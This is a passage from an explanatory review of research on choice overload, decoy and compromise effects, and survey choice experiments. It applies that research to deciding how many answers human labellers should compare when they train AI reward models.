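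The drop from 47% to 35% is not evidence of a lower β. If all the rivals were equally good, a constant β that gives 47% with four options would give only 18% with 13. But the tasks were not equally hard, because in half of them the larger set included an option with a 96% chance of winning, while the best of the four had a 71% chance.

A second study, *Decision-making Strategies and Performance among Seniors* (Besedeš, Deck and colleagues, 2011), gave 18 paper tasks to 65 people aged 60 or over at three activity centres in Louisiana. Each task had four, eight or 12 options and used coloured balls instead of cards. Participants started with $50 and lost $35 if their option did not cover the colour of the ball drawn for one randomly chosen task. They found the best option 46%, 35% and 34% of the time as the sets grew. But they picked from the top quarter of the set 46%, 66% and 61% of the time,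 compared with the 25% expected by chance at every size. On a more useful scale, from 0% for a random pick to 100% for the best one, their picks scored 51%, 50% and 52%, so larger sets did not make their choices worse by this measure.

They also estimated directly whether choices became noisier as options were added. The estimated change was almost exactly zero, but 65 people are too few to be conclusive. The result is compatible with β falling or rising by up to roughly a fifth between four options and 12. The estimate also measures how consistently people applied rules of thumb such as counting ticks, which they can do even when the rule is poor.

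Large sets did much more damage in the experiment with sums. Those sets were larger, but I suspect the effort of looking through the options also matters.

People can rule out a weak option at a glance in a table of ticks, but they have to work out a sum before they can judge it. Reading drafts of a summary is probably closer to working out sums.

### Splitting a large set into rounds

If people choose better from small sets, a designer could show a large set a few options at a time. Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Choice Overload without Reducing Choices*, tested two ways of doing this. The working-paper version, *Designing a Sequential Choice Architecture to Reduce Choice Overload* (2012), describes 111 people from an online panel, with an average age of 48, who chose among 16 card bets with a $25 prize. The best bet had about an 80% chance of winning and the worst about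 34%. Each person used three formats:

- *All at once*: pick one of the 16.
- *Sequential elimination*: pick one of four, then compare it with three new options, and so on for five rounds.
- *Sequential tournament*: pick one from each of four groups of four, then pick one of the four winners.

People found the best option 23% of the time when they saw all the options at once, 25% with elimination and 36% with the tournament. The tournament was significantly better than both other formats. Elimination did no better than showing all the options at once, although, like the tournament, it used sets of four.

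Part of the reason is that the best option has to win only twice in a tournament, but in elimination it has to win every round from its first appearance, which can mean five times. People also favoured the option they had already picked, as if its chance of winning were about ten percentage points higher, so an early mistake tended to survive. The same bias could affect any interface that keeps a "current best" draft on the screen and compares new drafts with it.

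A constant β explains most of the tournament's success, which Besedeš and colleagues attribute to relief from choice overload. Sixteen options include many weak ones, and each has a small chance of being chosen by mistake. In a tournament, a weak option has to be chosen by mistake twice to win. A logit model that uses the actual winning chances and one β for every set size, chosen to reproduce the 23%, predicts about 25% for elimination and a little over 30% for the tournament. With 111 people, the observed 36% is within sampling error of the tournament prediction. Splitting the set improved the final pick, but the result provides little evidence that people were less careful with 16 options.

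The tournament took 90% longer than choosing from all the options at once. But by the formula for information in a pick with errors, its final answer carried about 0.56 bits, compared with 0.21 for the single choice, so it still gave more information per unit of time.

Participants disliked the tournament. Before a fourth task, they ranked the formats, knowing that a higher rank made a format more likely to be used. Just over half ranked choosing from all the options at once first, and half ranked the tournament last. Even among the 30 people who had done best in the tournament, 73% preferred seeing all the options at once. A developer who asked labellers which format they liked would probably have chosen one of the less accurate ones.

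### Fewer options against fewer replies

The tournament both reduces the number of options shown at a time and increases the number of replies required. Schneider, Deck and colleagues (2018) varied these separately in *Optimizing Choice Architectures*. They gave 120 students at a Californian university six versions of a task with 16 card bets and a $20 prize, and paid them for one version chosen at random. In some versions, students rated each option on a seven-point scale of happy faces or named the most they would pay for it, and the computer gave them the option with the highest rating or price.

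| Format | Options shown at once | Replies | Best option found | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one from all | 16 | 1 | 74% | 79 s |
| Tournament | 4 | 5 | 76% | 172 s |
| Rate all together | 16 | 16 | 72% | 150 s |
| Price all together | 16 | 16 | 68% | 180 s |
| Rate one at a time | 1 | 16 | 59% | 135 s |
| Price one at a time | 1 | 16 | 52% | 161 s |

Showing one option at a time gave significantly worse results than showing all 16 together, for both ratings and prices. Students had to remember how they had judged earlier options to judge the next one consistently. The finding may not be robust, because in a follow-up where 60 other students might actually have to pay for an option, naming prices one at a time did about as well as naming them all together.

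The tournament took more than twice as long as a single pick and was no longer clearly better, possibly because it didn't help all students equally. Schneider and colleagues gave the students the cognitive reflection test, a set of questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Students with low scores found the best option 62% of the time when choosing from all the options at once and 55% of the time in the tournament. The figures were 74% and 84% for students with middling scores, and 88% and 90% for those with high scores.

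A small model explains how splitting could hurt. If a person errs with probability ε₄ on a set of four and ε₁₆ on a set of 16, the tournament finds the best option with probability (1 − ε₄)², because the person has to choose correctly twice. It beats a single pick only if

$$(1-\varepsilon_4)^2 > 1-\varepsilon_{16}$$

The data imply that low scorers erred 26% of the time with four options and 38% of the time with 16. Each reply was more accurate with four options, but the chance of getting two such replies right was only 55%, compared with 62% for a single reply with 16 options. Low scorers would have needed 79% accuracy on the small sets to break even. High scorers erred only 5% of the time on small sets, so requiring a second reply reduced their overall accuracy only slightly.

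This trade-off is real, but the evidence for when one side outweighs the other is weak. The difference was not statistically significant for low scorers or across all students. Splitting also had less room to improve choices with these options. The best option had an 80% chance of winning, the second 73% and the third 66%, so careful students mostly risked confusing the top two, which they had to compare in either format.

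The times support the idea that people skim large sets. Students spent about five seconds per option when they saw all 16 at once, and nearly nine seconds per option in the tournament, which showed them 20 options counting repeats. Some of the difference comes from loading and confirming extra screens, but at the same reading pace, the four additional options would have made the tournament only 25% longer.

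Mistakes in early rounds would also harm a reward model less than these accuracy figures suggest. Schneider and colleagues counted only the final pick, so one wrong reply made the whole tournament count as wrong. A reward model learns from every round, so it can still use the other four replies after a mistake in the first group.

### Tastes without an answer key

Everyone prefers more money, so when two people in any of these experiments pick different options, at least one has made a mistake. People can disagree about summaries without either being wrong, so greater disagreement in a larger set could come from carelessness or from extra summaries that appeal to different tastes.

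The values in these tasks are also fixed before anyone sees the options. A sum has the same answer whichever other sums are on the screen, but a person reading summaries may only discover that they care about brevity when they see a short one next to a long one. In a task with a known best answer, any such influence from the other options counts as an error, though it could be how people form a preference.

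These tasks also can't measure how much people lose by stopping early when the options are a matter of taste. Caplin and colleagues could measure the loss in dollars, and it averaged $7.12 a round for sets of 40 long sums. A labeller who picks the first summary they like may have missed one they would have liked much more, or may have missed nothing.

Recording provisional choices is one part of the method that does carry over. In a companion paper, *Search, Choice, and Revealed Preference*, Caplin and Dean point out that a final choice need not show a preference over options the person never considered. But a person who switches from one option to another has seen both, so the switch shows a preference even without an answer key. If the switches form a cycle, such as A to B to C and back to A, the person cannot be following one stable ranking. A labelling interface could log such switches,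 and a reward model could be trained on the comparisons people actually made.

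## Experiments on choice overload and on adding a third option

Consumer researchers measure whether people choose anything and how satisfied they are with their choice, because the choices they study have no correct answer. They call it choice overload when a larger set of options makes people less likely to choose or less satisfied with what they chose.

### The jam study

The best-known experiment is in *When Choice is Demotivating* (2000), by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper. They set up a tasting table in an upscale Californian grocery store, sometimes with six jams and sometimes with 24. Everyone who stopped at the table got a coupon for $1 off a jar. Misuraca, Nixon and colleagues (2024), in *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, report the share of shoppers who stopped and the share of those who bought jam. Multiplying the two gives the share of all passers-by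 who bought jam.

| | 6 jams | 24 jams |
|---|---|---|
| Passers-by who stopped | 40% | 60% |
| Purchases among people who stopped | 30% | 3% |
| Purchases among all passers-by | 12% | 1.8% |

The tenfold difference that people usually quote is among shoppers who stopped, and those two groups may not be comparable, because the larger display attracted people who would have walked past the smaller one and may never have intended to buy jam. The purchase rate per passer-by avoids this problem and still differs by a factor of almost seven.

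Iyengar and Lepper also had people choose from six or 30 chocolates. Those who chose from 30 were less satisfied with their chocolate (5.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.3). They were also less likely to take a box of chocolates as payment instead of money (12%, compared with 48%).

### A mean effect of zero

Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. They expressed each result as the difference in outcome between the small and large sets, measured in standard deviations, with positive numbers indicating overload. The jam study's result was 0.77. The mean over all the experiments was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.12.

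The results varied much more than chance would explain. The true effect seems to vary between settings, with a standard deviation of about 0.35, so larger sets probably do harm in some settings and help in others. Excluding the six highest and six lowest results removed most of the unexplained variation, and the mean was still about zero.

The original findings were also hard to replicate. Scheibehenne repeated the jam study with 504 people in an upscale German supermarket and found an effect size of 0.02. An attempt to replicate the chocolate study also failed. Published experiments reported more overload than unpublished ones, and older experiments reported more than recent ones, as we would expect if journals at first favoured the surprising result.

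For AI labelling, a bigger problem is the set sizes. The small sets in these experiments had seven options on average and the large ones 34, while InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers. Most of this research therefore compares the larger labelling sets with sets that no labeller would see. Three experiments come closer:

| Options | Choice | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
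| 3 against 10 | Various products | 69 | 0.48 |
| 3 against 12 | Chocolates | 60 | −0.17 |
| 3 against 12 | Red wine | 280 | −0.08 |

Weighted by their precision, these also average out to about zero.

### When overload appears

Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 people. They, however, found a significant overall effect of set size once they accounted for four conditions that make overload more likely: a complex set of options, a difficult task, uncertainty about one's own preferences, and a goal of saving effort.

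The two analyses conflict less than they appear to, because researchers often design one version of an experiment to produce overload and another to remove it, and the average of the two describes neither well. In two experiments that Chernev published in 2003, for example, people chose from four or 16 chocolates. The overload effects were 0.72 and 0.57 among people who had not described their ideal chocolate beforehand. They were −0.36 and −0.33 among those who had, which means that this group did better with the larger set. It would therefore help a developer to know which group labellers resemble.

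Misuraca and colleagues describe a set of options as complex when it has several attractive options, no clear winner, and strengths that are hard to compare. Sets of AI answers often fit this description. The answers usually come from the same model, so they may be about equally good, and a labeller may have to weigh one answer's accuracy against another's clarity. The risk of choice overload should be lower when one answer is obviously the best.

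Task difficulty depends on how many attributes describe each option, how much time people have, and whether they must justify their choice. In the data that Scheibehenne and colleagues collected, the overload effect for pencils was −0.12 when one attribute described each pencil and 0.81 when six did. For chocolates it was 0.08 without time pressure and 1.21 with it, though only 21 people took part in each version. Long answers differ in many ways, so labelling them is probably difficult by this standard. Tight time limits or a demand for written reasons would make it harder.

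Uncertainty about preferences varies more between projects. A labeller who knows no tax law but has to judge an answer about it is like a shopper facing unfamiliar jams. Written guidelines may help in the same way as describing an ideal chocolate. If the guidelines put accuracy before style, the labeller has one less trade-off to settle.

The last condition, wanting to save effort, seems likely to hold for people who do hundreds of similar paid tasks. They also have to choose, and Misuraca and colleagues report that people who must choose are more prone to overload than people who are only browsing. But the same review reports that people who chose wine, ice cream or school courses for someone else were more satisfied after choosing from larger sets. Labellers often judge which answer would be best for another user, so this exception may apply to them.

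Labelling therefore meets most of the conditions for choice overload, at least in principle. But satisfaction and purchases are poor substitutes for the consistency parameter β, because a labeller can dislike a set of nine answers and still rank them carefully. The research applies more directly to labellers who skip queries and to chatbot users, who can ignore a request to compare answers.

### A peak that moves

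Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Reconciling the Paradoxical Findings of Choice Overload Through an Analytical Lens*, offer another explanation for the conflicting results. They argue that satisfaction first rises with the number of options, because people are more likely to find something that suits them, and then falls as comparing the options becomes too much work. The number of options at which satisfaction peaks differs between settings.

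Most experiments compare only two set sizes, so they can miss such a curve. Suppose the curve is symmetrical and an experiment compares six options with 24. It will show overload if the peak is below 15, a benefit from more options if it is above 15, and no effect if it is exactly 15. Zhang and Xu showed mathematically and in simulations that the pattern of conflicting results in the literature would probably arise only if the curve has a peak and the peak moves.

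*The Choice Overload Effect in Online Recommender Systems* (Long, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with 1.6 million shoppers. The shoppers had asked sellers on the Chinese platform Alibaba about a product without buying it, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*. They then received a message that showed the product alone or with one, two or three similar ones. They were most likely to click and buy when they saw two products, and less likely with three or four.

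About two-thirds of the fall in purchases came from people who did not start looking. This suggests that the larger sets put people off before they had compared anything. A chatbot user who sees an optional request to compare four answers might react the same way. A paid labeller has to open the query anyway, so the result is weaker evidence about labelling work.

### Why the usual test can miss overload

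Many of these experiments test for overload by checking whether more people choose nothing, or keep a default option, when the set is larger. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2026), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that this test is too weak. A larger set is more likely to contain something a person wants, so without overload fewer people should choose nothing. If the share stays the same, there may already be overload that the test misses.

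They use the jam study as an example. Suppose each shopper has the same chance p of liking any particular jam enough to buy it, and that liking one jam says nothing about liking another. A shopper who sees six jams buys nothing only if they like none of them. Since 12% bought jam,

$$(1-p)^6 = 0.88$$

which gives a p of about 2%. With 24 jams, the share of shoppers who buy should be

$$1-(1-p)^{24} = 1-0.88^4 \approx 40\%$$

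The usual test would detect overload only if the purchase rate fell below 12%. A rate of 20% would look like a benefit of variety, even though only half of the expected buyers had bought something.

Dean and colleagues acknowledge that independent tastes are a strong assumption. Some people never buy jam, and someone who likes raspberry jam probably likes strawberry too. If the same 12% of shoppers liked every jam and nobody else liked any, the expected rate with 24 jams would still be 12%. The right benchmark is therefore between 12% and 40%. The original result of 1.8% is below this range, so the argument matters most for experiments that found no difference. For example, some overload might have gone undetected in the German supermarket experiment.

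Choices from several smaller sets can narrow the range. Suppose 20% of people choose item A when the only alternative is a default, and the same is true of B and of C. Suppose also that 40% choose an item over the default when they see any two of the items. Since 40% is the sum of the two 20% shares, nobody prefers both items in any pair to the default. The three groups therefore don't overlap, so 60% of people should choose an item when they see all three. If only 45% did, that would be overload, even though 45% is higher than the share for any smaller set.

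This reasoning uses a random utility model, in which each person has a fixed ranking of the options but rankings may differ between people. The logit choice model is a special case. Dean and colleagues examined 32 earlier studies that had measured overload by default choices. Twenty of them had used only one smaller set, so they could not have run the stronger test.

### Overload at three options

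Dean and colleagues then ran an experiment with 1,832 people recruited online. Each question offered a default of seven points, which was already selected at the top of the screen. The other options came from a set of 12 sums written in words, such as "four minus two minus one plus seven". One sum was worth ten points, one eight, one seven, and the other nine less. Each person answered ten questions, of which nine showed the default with one or two sums and one showed it with all 12. Each person earned 50 cents per point on one question, which the computer picked at random.

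People kept the default 22% of the time in the full set of 13 options and 71% of the time in the smaller sets, so by the usual test the larger set did no harm. But keeping the default was correct in most of the small sets, because they contained no sum worth more than seven points. The result changes when the comparison includes only sets with a better option. The table below uses the counts that Dean and colleagues published for each set, pooled across sets of the same type.

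| Sums shown with the seven-point default | Options in total | Kept the default |
|---|---|---|
| The eight-point sum | 2 | 9% |
| The eight-point sum and one worth seven or less | 3 | 18% |
| The ten-point sum | 2 | 10% |
| The ten-point sum and one worth seven or less | 3 | 15% |
| Both the eight-point and the ten-point sum | 3 | 11% |
| All 12 sums | 13 | 22% |

Adding one useless sum as an option alongside the eight-point sum doubled the share of people who kept the default. The share rose in all 20 possible pairings of a useless sum with one of the two good sums. Going from three options to 13 raised it further, but by less than one might expect from ten more options.

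The formal tests support this finding, as the default share in the full set was too high for any random utility model to explain. The choices from sets of two and three alone also failed to fit such a model (p = 0.005). The data did fit a model in which some people switch to the default once they see three or more options. Dean and colleagues had not expected overload in such small sets, because earlier research had looked for it only in much larger ones.

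The evidence for overload is weaker at three options than at 13. When only the first half of the participants were analyzed, a model in which overload occurs only in the full set was no longer rejected (p = 0.25). The most conservative test for a difference between sets of two and three options also narrowly missed significance.

Dean and colleagues deliberately chose a setting that was likely to produce overload. Participants could take the default without effort, and the reward for working out the sums was small. The ten-point sum paid $1.50 more than the default, but only one question in ten counted, so the average gain was 15 cents, or five cents for the eight-point sum. Many people may have sensibly decided that seven points were good enough, which is the satisficing that Caplin and colleagues observed with similar sums.

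An unattractive default seems to prevent choice overload. In an experiment by Aguiar and colleagues (2023), people chose from every possible subset of six lotteries, with a default that was obviously worse than the rest. The stronger tests found no overload. If labellers are paid as much for skipping as for answering, skipping is an attractive default, and they will probably skip more often as the number of options grows. If they are paid nothing for skipping, they have more reason to answer, though they may answer carelessly.

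### The attraction and compromise effects

Even a person who always answers may choose differently when a third option appears. Researchers call this a context effect, and it can't occur in a single pairwise comparison, which has only two options.

The best-known case is the attraction effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described in 1982. In *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues illustrate it with a choice between two trips that both include free coffee. In their example, 70% of people prefer Paris and 30% prefer London. A third trip is then added, to London without the coffee. Almost nobody should want it, but it makes the London trip with coffee look good and raises that trip's share to 40%. The third trip is a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the others but not clearly worse than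 the rest.

Researchers describe a compromise effect, in which an option gains appeal because it is in the middle. As an invented example, suppose that travellers split evenly between a hotel costing $80 with a rating of 7 and one costing $120 with a rating of 8. A third hotel, costing $160 with a rating of 9, is then added, and 20% of travellers choose it. If the $120 hotel now gets 45% and the $80 hotel 35%, the $120 hotel has gained an advantage over the $80 one. People comparing short, medium and long answers might favour the medium one in the same way.

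### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The logit choice model rules out both effects, because it keeps the odds between two options the same whatever else is in the set. Researchers call this assumption independence of irrelevant alternatives. It follows from the model's formula, since the sum over the whole set S cancels out of the odds of option i over option j:

$$\frac{P(i \mid S)}{P(j \mid S)} = \frac{\exp(\beta r_i)}{\exp(\beta r_j)} = \exp\big(\beta(r_i - r_j)\big)$$

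In the trip example, the odds of Paris over London are 70 to 30, or 2.3. Suppose 2% of people choose the decoy. The logit model then predicts 68.6% for Paris and 29.4% for London with coffee, which keeps the odds at 2.3. The actual shares would be 58% and 40%, with odds of 1.45. A system with β = 1 would estimate the difference in value between the trips as 0.85 from the pair and 0.37 from the set of three. More data from the same three trips would not correct the error.

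The attraction effect also violates a weaker rule called regularity, which holds that adding an option can't increase the share of an existing one. London's share rose from 30% to 40%, which is impossible under any random utility model. In the compromise example, the middle hotel's share fell from 50% to 45%, which is consistent with regularity. But its odds against the cheap hotel rose from 1 to 1.29, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

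Near-copies cause a simpler problem, which researchers call the similarity effect. Suppose people are evenly split between drafts B and D, and a developer adds a draft almost identical to B. The people who like B now divide between the two versions, so each version gets 25% of the choices and D gets 50%. A logit model fitted to these choices would give D a higher score than B, though people like them equally. This could easily happen when one model writes all the drafts.

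A full ranking can avoid this error. Half of the labellers would rank D above both versions of B, and the other half below both. Splitting the rankings into pairs then correctly gives B and D equal numbers of wins. However, rankings do not protect against a decoy that changes how people compare the other two options.

### Do decoys work outside the laboratory?

Later researchers questioned how common the attraction effect is. In *The Limits of Attraction* (2014), Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin found the effect when options were described with numbers, such as a price and a quality score, but it often disappeared when people saw pictures instead. Huber, Payne and Puto replied in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014) that a decoy can work only if people notice that it is worse than one of the other options and don't already have a strong preference.

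The dispute has continued with simpler visual tasks. In *Perceptual Decoys Do Not Reliably Bias Choice*, Ibarra and Suri (2025) tried to replicate a decoy effect that other researchers had reported in rhesus macaques, and found no reliable bias. De Peuter and colleagues, however, cite context effects in gambles, product choices and perceptual judgements, and even in jays and honeybees, though they accept that such effects won't appear in every preference query.

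If Huber, Payne and Puto are right about when decoys work, most sets of AI answers probably don't contain an effective one. Two long answers usually differ in many ways, so raters can't easily see that one is worse in every respect. An effective decoy is more likely when a model produces two nearly identical answers and one contains an obvious mistake. The correct version may then take votes from a third answer that is just as good.

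### Learning values with a more human-like model

A learning system can also account for context effects instead of avoiding them. De Peuter and colleagues presented a method for this at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It builds on a psychological theory by Andrew Howes and others, in which people have stable values but perceive them imperfectly.

In this theory, a person choosing between options has two kinds of evidence. The first is an impression of each option's overall value, with random error. The second is a set of comparisons, sometimes wrong, of whether one option in each pair is higher, lower or about the same on each attribute. The person combines all this evidence into a best estimate of each option's value and picks the option with the highest estimate.

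Decoys then affect even someone who reasons well. The London trip with coffee beats the decoy on one attribute and matches it on the others, which suggests it is a fairly good trip. The Paris trip has no such clear advantage over the decoy. Since the person is unsure how valuable the trips are, this evidence can change their choice without changing what they want.

Working backwards from choices to values is difficult because the learning system has no access to the person's impressions. It has to average over everything they might have perceived, which takes too much computation. De Peuter and colleagues trained two neural networks on simulated choices to approximate this calculation. The first estimates the value a person would assign to each option after a given set of impressions. The second predicts how likely the person is to pick each option. The system can then search for the values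 that best explain the real choices. In an extended version, the importance of each attribute also depends on the average attributes of the set of options.

The table shows how much each model reduced the error in predicting new choices, compared with the logit model, on four datasets of human choices.

| Choices | Options per query | Human-like model | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 3 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
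| Rental properties | 3 | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Shapes of voting districts | 2 | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Alternative-fuel cars | 6 | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The error is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when a model gives low probability to what people chose. The gains are modest, and researchers had built the hotel and property sets to produce context effects. For the cars, a simpler model that only adjusts the importance of attributes did better, reducing the error by 1.7%. De Peuter and colleagues suspect that they had too few sets of cars to train their networks well.

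A model that predicts choices only slightly better than another can still give a much better estimate of what people value. In the district data, people had picked the more compact of two voting districts, and separate groups had ranked larger sets of districts. De Peuter and colleagues estimated values from the pairwise choices and checked whether those values predicted the rankings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the logit model scored 0.16 and the human-like model 0.62. The difference was significant, though there were only six sets of rankings. Because the pairwise choices had no third option to distort them, the logit model's low score also shows that using pairwise queries isn't enough to make the model reliable.

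The method also learned faster from few answers. The system used recorded choices between properties from 75 people and selected up to 25 queries for each person. At every step after the first answer, both versions of the human-like model predicted the remaining choices better than the logit model did.

However, the system is not ready for language-model answers. It needs a list of attributes for each option, such as price and rating, and De Peuter and colleagues note that it does not account for the effort of reading and interpreting a text. Each trained model handles only one set size, so a developer who wanted to mix pairs with sets of four would need to train two models.

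## Survey experiments that vary the number of alternatives

De Peuter and colleagues' method needs a list of attributes for every option. Economists who estimate the value of parks, transport or food already have such lists, because they write the options themselves. In a discrete choice experiment, they describe several versions of something, such as a restored wetland or a journey to work, and ask people which they prefer. The sets are usually about as large as those in AI labelling. *Modeling the Choices of Individual Decision-Makers by Combining Efficient Choice Experiment Designs* (Louviere, Street and colleagues, 2008) cites an earlier estimate that four options with eight attributes were typical.

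### A sample question

In *The Effects of the Number of Alternatives in Choice Experiment Questions*, Weng, Morrison and colleagues (2017) asked residents of New South Wales about plans to restore the Macquarie Marshes, an Australian wetland that has shrunk because of irrigation and drought. Under each plan, the government would buy water rights from farmers, and households would pay through a one-off increase in water rates. The example below combines attribute levels from their survey.

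| | Current situation | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wetland area | 500 km² | 700 km² | 1,100 km² |
| Waterbirds breed | Every 8 years | Every 6 years | Every 2 years |
| Endangered and protected bird species | 6 | 12 | 25 |
| Irrigation jobs | 4,400 | 4,200 | 3,800 |
| Cost to your household | None | $50 | $200 |

Each person answered eight questions like this, with different plans each time. One option was always the current situation, which economists call the status quo, so a question with one plan has a set size of two and a question with three plans has a set size of four.

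### Estimating β for each set size

Economists usually assume that an option's value is a weighted sum of its attributes. If x_ia is the level of attribute a in option i, and w_a is its weight, then

$$V_i = \sum_a w_a x_{ia}, \qquad P(i \mid S) = \frac{\exp(\beta_K V_i)}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(\beta_K V_j)}$$

This is the logit choice model with a separate consistency parameter β for each set size K. Economists call it a heteroscedastic logit model because the amount of random error can differ between questions. They randomly assign people to set sizes, so the groups should have similar tastes, and estimate one set of weights for everyone. They fix β at 1 for one set size and estimate the others relative to it.

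Suppose that when people choose between two plans, an extra 100 km² of wetland adds 0.4 to a plan's value and each extra dollar of cost subtracts 0.01. People would then pay $40 for the extra wetland. If the best-fitting weights for sets of four are 0.2 and 0.005, people would still pay $40, but β has halved. If the weights are 0.2 and 0.01, they would pay only $20. A change in β alone can't explain that drop, because β multiplies every weight by the same amount. The larger set has changed how much people seem to value wetland relative to money, as well as how reliably they choose the plan they prefer.

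The estimate of β also depends on the rest of the model. If some people care about birds and others about jobs, a model with one set of weights treats part of this disagreement as random error. Weng and colleagues let the weights vary between people, but they point out that their model then can't separate differences in taste from differences in β.

### From two options to six

The experiments differ on which set size gives the most consistent answers. In *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, DeShazo and Fermo (2002) found that random error fell and then rose as they added options, so β was highest at an intermediate set size.

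In *Assessing the influence of design dimensions on stated choice experiment estimates*, Caussade, Ortúzar and colleagues (2005) varied the number of options, the number of attributes, the number of levels per attribute, the range of those levels, and the number of questions in a travel survey in Chile. All five affected β, but they found no systematic effect on how much people would pay, which suggests that the designs changed the noise in the answers more than the preferences they revealed.

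In a British follow-up, *Effects of Stated Choice Design Dimensions on Model Estimates* (2010), Chintakayala, Hess and colleagues found a smaller effect of complexity than they expected. Some of the more complex designs even gave a higher β. They concluded that people could cope adequately with large numbers of options, attributes and questions.

Chung, Boyer and Han (2011), in *How many choice sets and alternatives are optimal?*, varied the number of options and the number of questions, and found that five options and six questions gave the most consistent answers. The reading-time calculation for errorless picks also gave five options, but this is a coincidence, because that calculation maximized information per minute instead of consistency. If β is higher with five options than with two, larger sets have an advantage beyond the extra comparisons they provide. Unlike Caussade and colleagues,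 Chung and colleagues found that the design could also change how much people would pay.

### One plan, two plans or three

Weng and colleagues randomly assigned 1,827 people to questions with one, two or three plans. The second row of the table is a rough benchmark that assumes the odds of choosing any one plan over the status quo stay at 53 to 47, as they were with a single plan.

| | One plan | Two plans | Three plans |
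|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the status quo | 47% | 28% | 37% |
| Expected at constant odds | 47% | 31% | 23% |
| Found the information confusing | 11% | 15% | 16% |
| Found it hard to pick | 12% | 17% | 16% |

People chose the status quo less often with two plans than with one, and the drop was about as large as the benchmark predicts. With three plans, they chose it more often than with two. If the plans were equally attractive in each version, this increase would violate regularity, so no random utility model could explain it. The increase looks like the choice overload that Dean and colleagues found with a seven-point default. But the survey software may have combined the attributes differently in each version, so the three-plan questions could have contained less attractive plans.

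Weng and colleagues also interpret their model's poorer fit in larger sets as a possible sign of complexity. This is weak evidence, because the measures of fit get worse with more options even if β is constant. Random guessing gives a negative log-likelihood of 0.69 per question with two options and 1.39 with four.

Weng and colleagues' conclusions about willingness to pay changed between reports. Their first conference paper found no significant differences between the versions with one, two and three plans. In a presentation about a week later, they reported a difference between one plan and three, and recommended using one. The journal article, *Effects of the number of alternatives in public good discrete choice experiments* (2021), reports that two and three plans gave similar estimates, but the results for one plan did not match them. It supports using one plan and advises caution with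 more.

This recommendation depends heavily on theory. Nobody knows the true value of the marshes, so the disagreement between versions does not by itself show which one is wrong. Weng and colleagues used the one-plan version as the benchmark because economic theory predicts honest answers to a single binary question.

*From simple to complex* (Vossler and Zawojska, 2025) provides stronger evidence because its online field experiment used real financial incentives. A single binary question and a series of binary questions gave equal estimates of willingness to pay, but a series of three-option questions gave lower estimates. The added complexity led some people to choose the status quo repeatedly, and the value of one good depended on which other good was in the set. Vossler and Zawojska concluded that these effects outweighed the statistical advantage of asking about three options.

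This is good evidence against adding a third option when people can easily fall back on the status quo. A labeller who has to rank three drafts has no such fallback, unless the screen lets them skip the query or declare a tie. Without one, complexity might make their answers more random, which would damage a reward model in a different way.

### Letting people choose the set size

In *The Self Selection of Complexity in Choice Experiments*, Burton and Rigby (2012) let people decide whether to answer questions with three, four or six options. About 30% chose six. People whose earlier answers were most consistent were the most likely to choose the largest sets.

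Burton and Rigby suggest letting people choose how many options they see, to match them with questions they can handle, since researchers can't observe ability or commitment directly. A labelling company could do the same, but it couldn't then compare the groups to find the best set size, because the most careful labellers would choose the largest sets and make those sets look more reliable than they are.

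The number of options people choose to see may also be a poor guide to how well they will do. Most of the people who did best in the card-bet tournament still preferred to see all the bets at once. A company would need to check that labellers who choose to see six drafts judge them consistently.

### Why the best number differs

These surveys differ in how much people have to read. A marsh question with three plans and the status quo has 20 facts to compare. A campground survey, described below, had six options with 14 attributes each, or 84 facts. An extra option adds much more work in the campground survey, so the best number of options for one survey may be too many for another.

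A larger set is also more likely to contain something the person likes, which economists call matching. Someone who would pay up to $100 for more birds may reject a $200 plan and accept a $75 one. Matching explains why fewer people chose the status quo when a second plan was available, and DeShazo and Fermo's result may reflect it too. If the model has the right weights, matching shouldn't raise β, because the model already predicts that people choose more reliably when one option is much better. But if the model omits something people care about, a good match can look like greater consistency.

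Fatigue could reduce the best number of alternatives per question in a long survey. In all three versions of the marsh survey, people became more likely to choose the status quo as they answered more questions. But *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a Swedish study of beef choices that asked each person 22 questions, cites tests on five other surveys that found no fatigue effects.

The difficulty of a choice also depends on how similar the options are. Choosing among six plans may be easier than choosing between two if one of the six is clearly the best and each of the two is better in a different way. An experiment that changes only the number of options can therefore change the difficulty by a lot or a little, depending on which options it adds.

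### Measuring difficulty with entropy

Swait and Adamowicz (1996), in *The Effect of Choice Environment and Task Demands on Consumer Behavior*, combined the number of options and their similarity in one measure. If P_i is the probability that someone chooses option i, the entropy of the set is

$$H = -\sum_i P_i \ln P_i$$

Entropy is zero when one option is certain to win and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K options are equally likely to win. The reading-time calculation uses the same quantity measured in bits, and one bit equals 0.69 of the units used here.

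Calculating entropy requires the choice probabilities that the survey is meant to estimate, so Swait and Adamowicz used rough estimates. They put all attributes on a common scale, weighted them equally and calculated logit probabilities from the totals. Limited tests with better-informed weights did not change their conclusions.

They then let β depend on the entropy of each question, with separate terms for the total entropy of the questions a person had already answered. They applied this model to six surveys, with about 3,800 respondents in total, on campgrounds, caribou conservation, moose-hunting sites, transport to a tourist site, orange juice and consumer loans. Within each survey, every question had the same number of options, between three and six.

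Difficulty had an effect at or near the 5% significance level in four of the six surveys, and was clearest for the campgrounds. Swait and Adamowicz could not reject the hypothesis that current difficulty had the same effect in all six, so they estimated a common curve:

$$\beta \propto \exp(0.296H - 0.152H^2)$$

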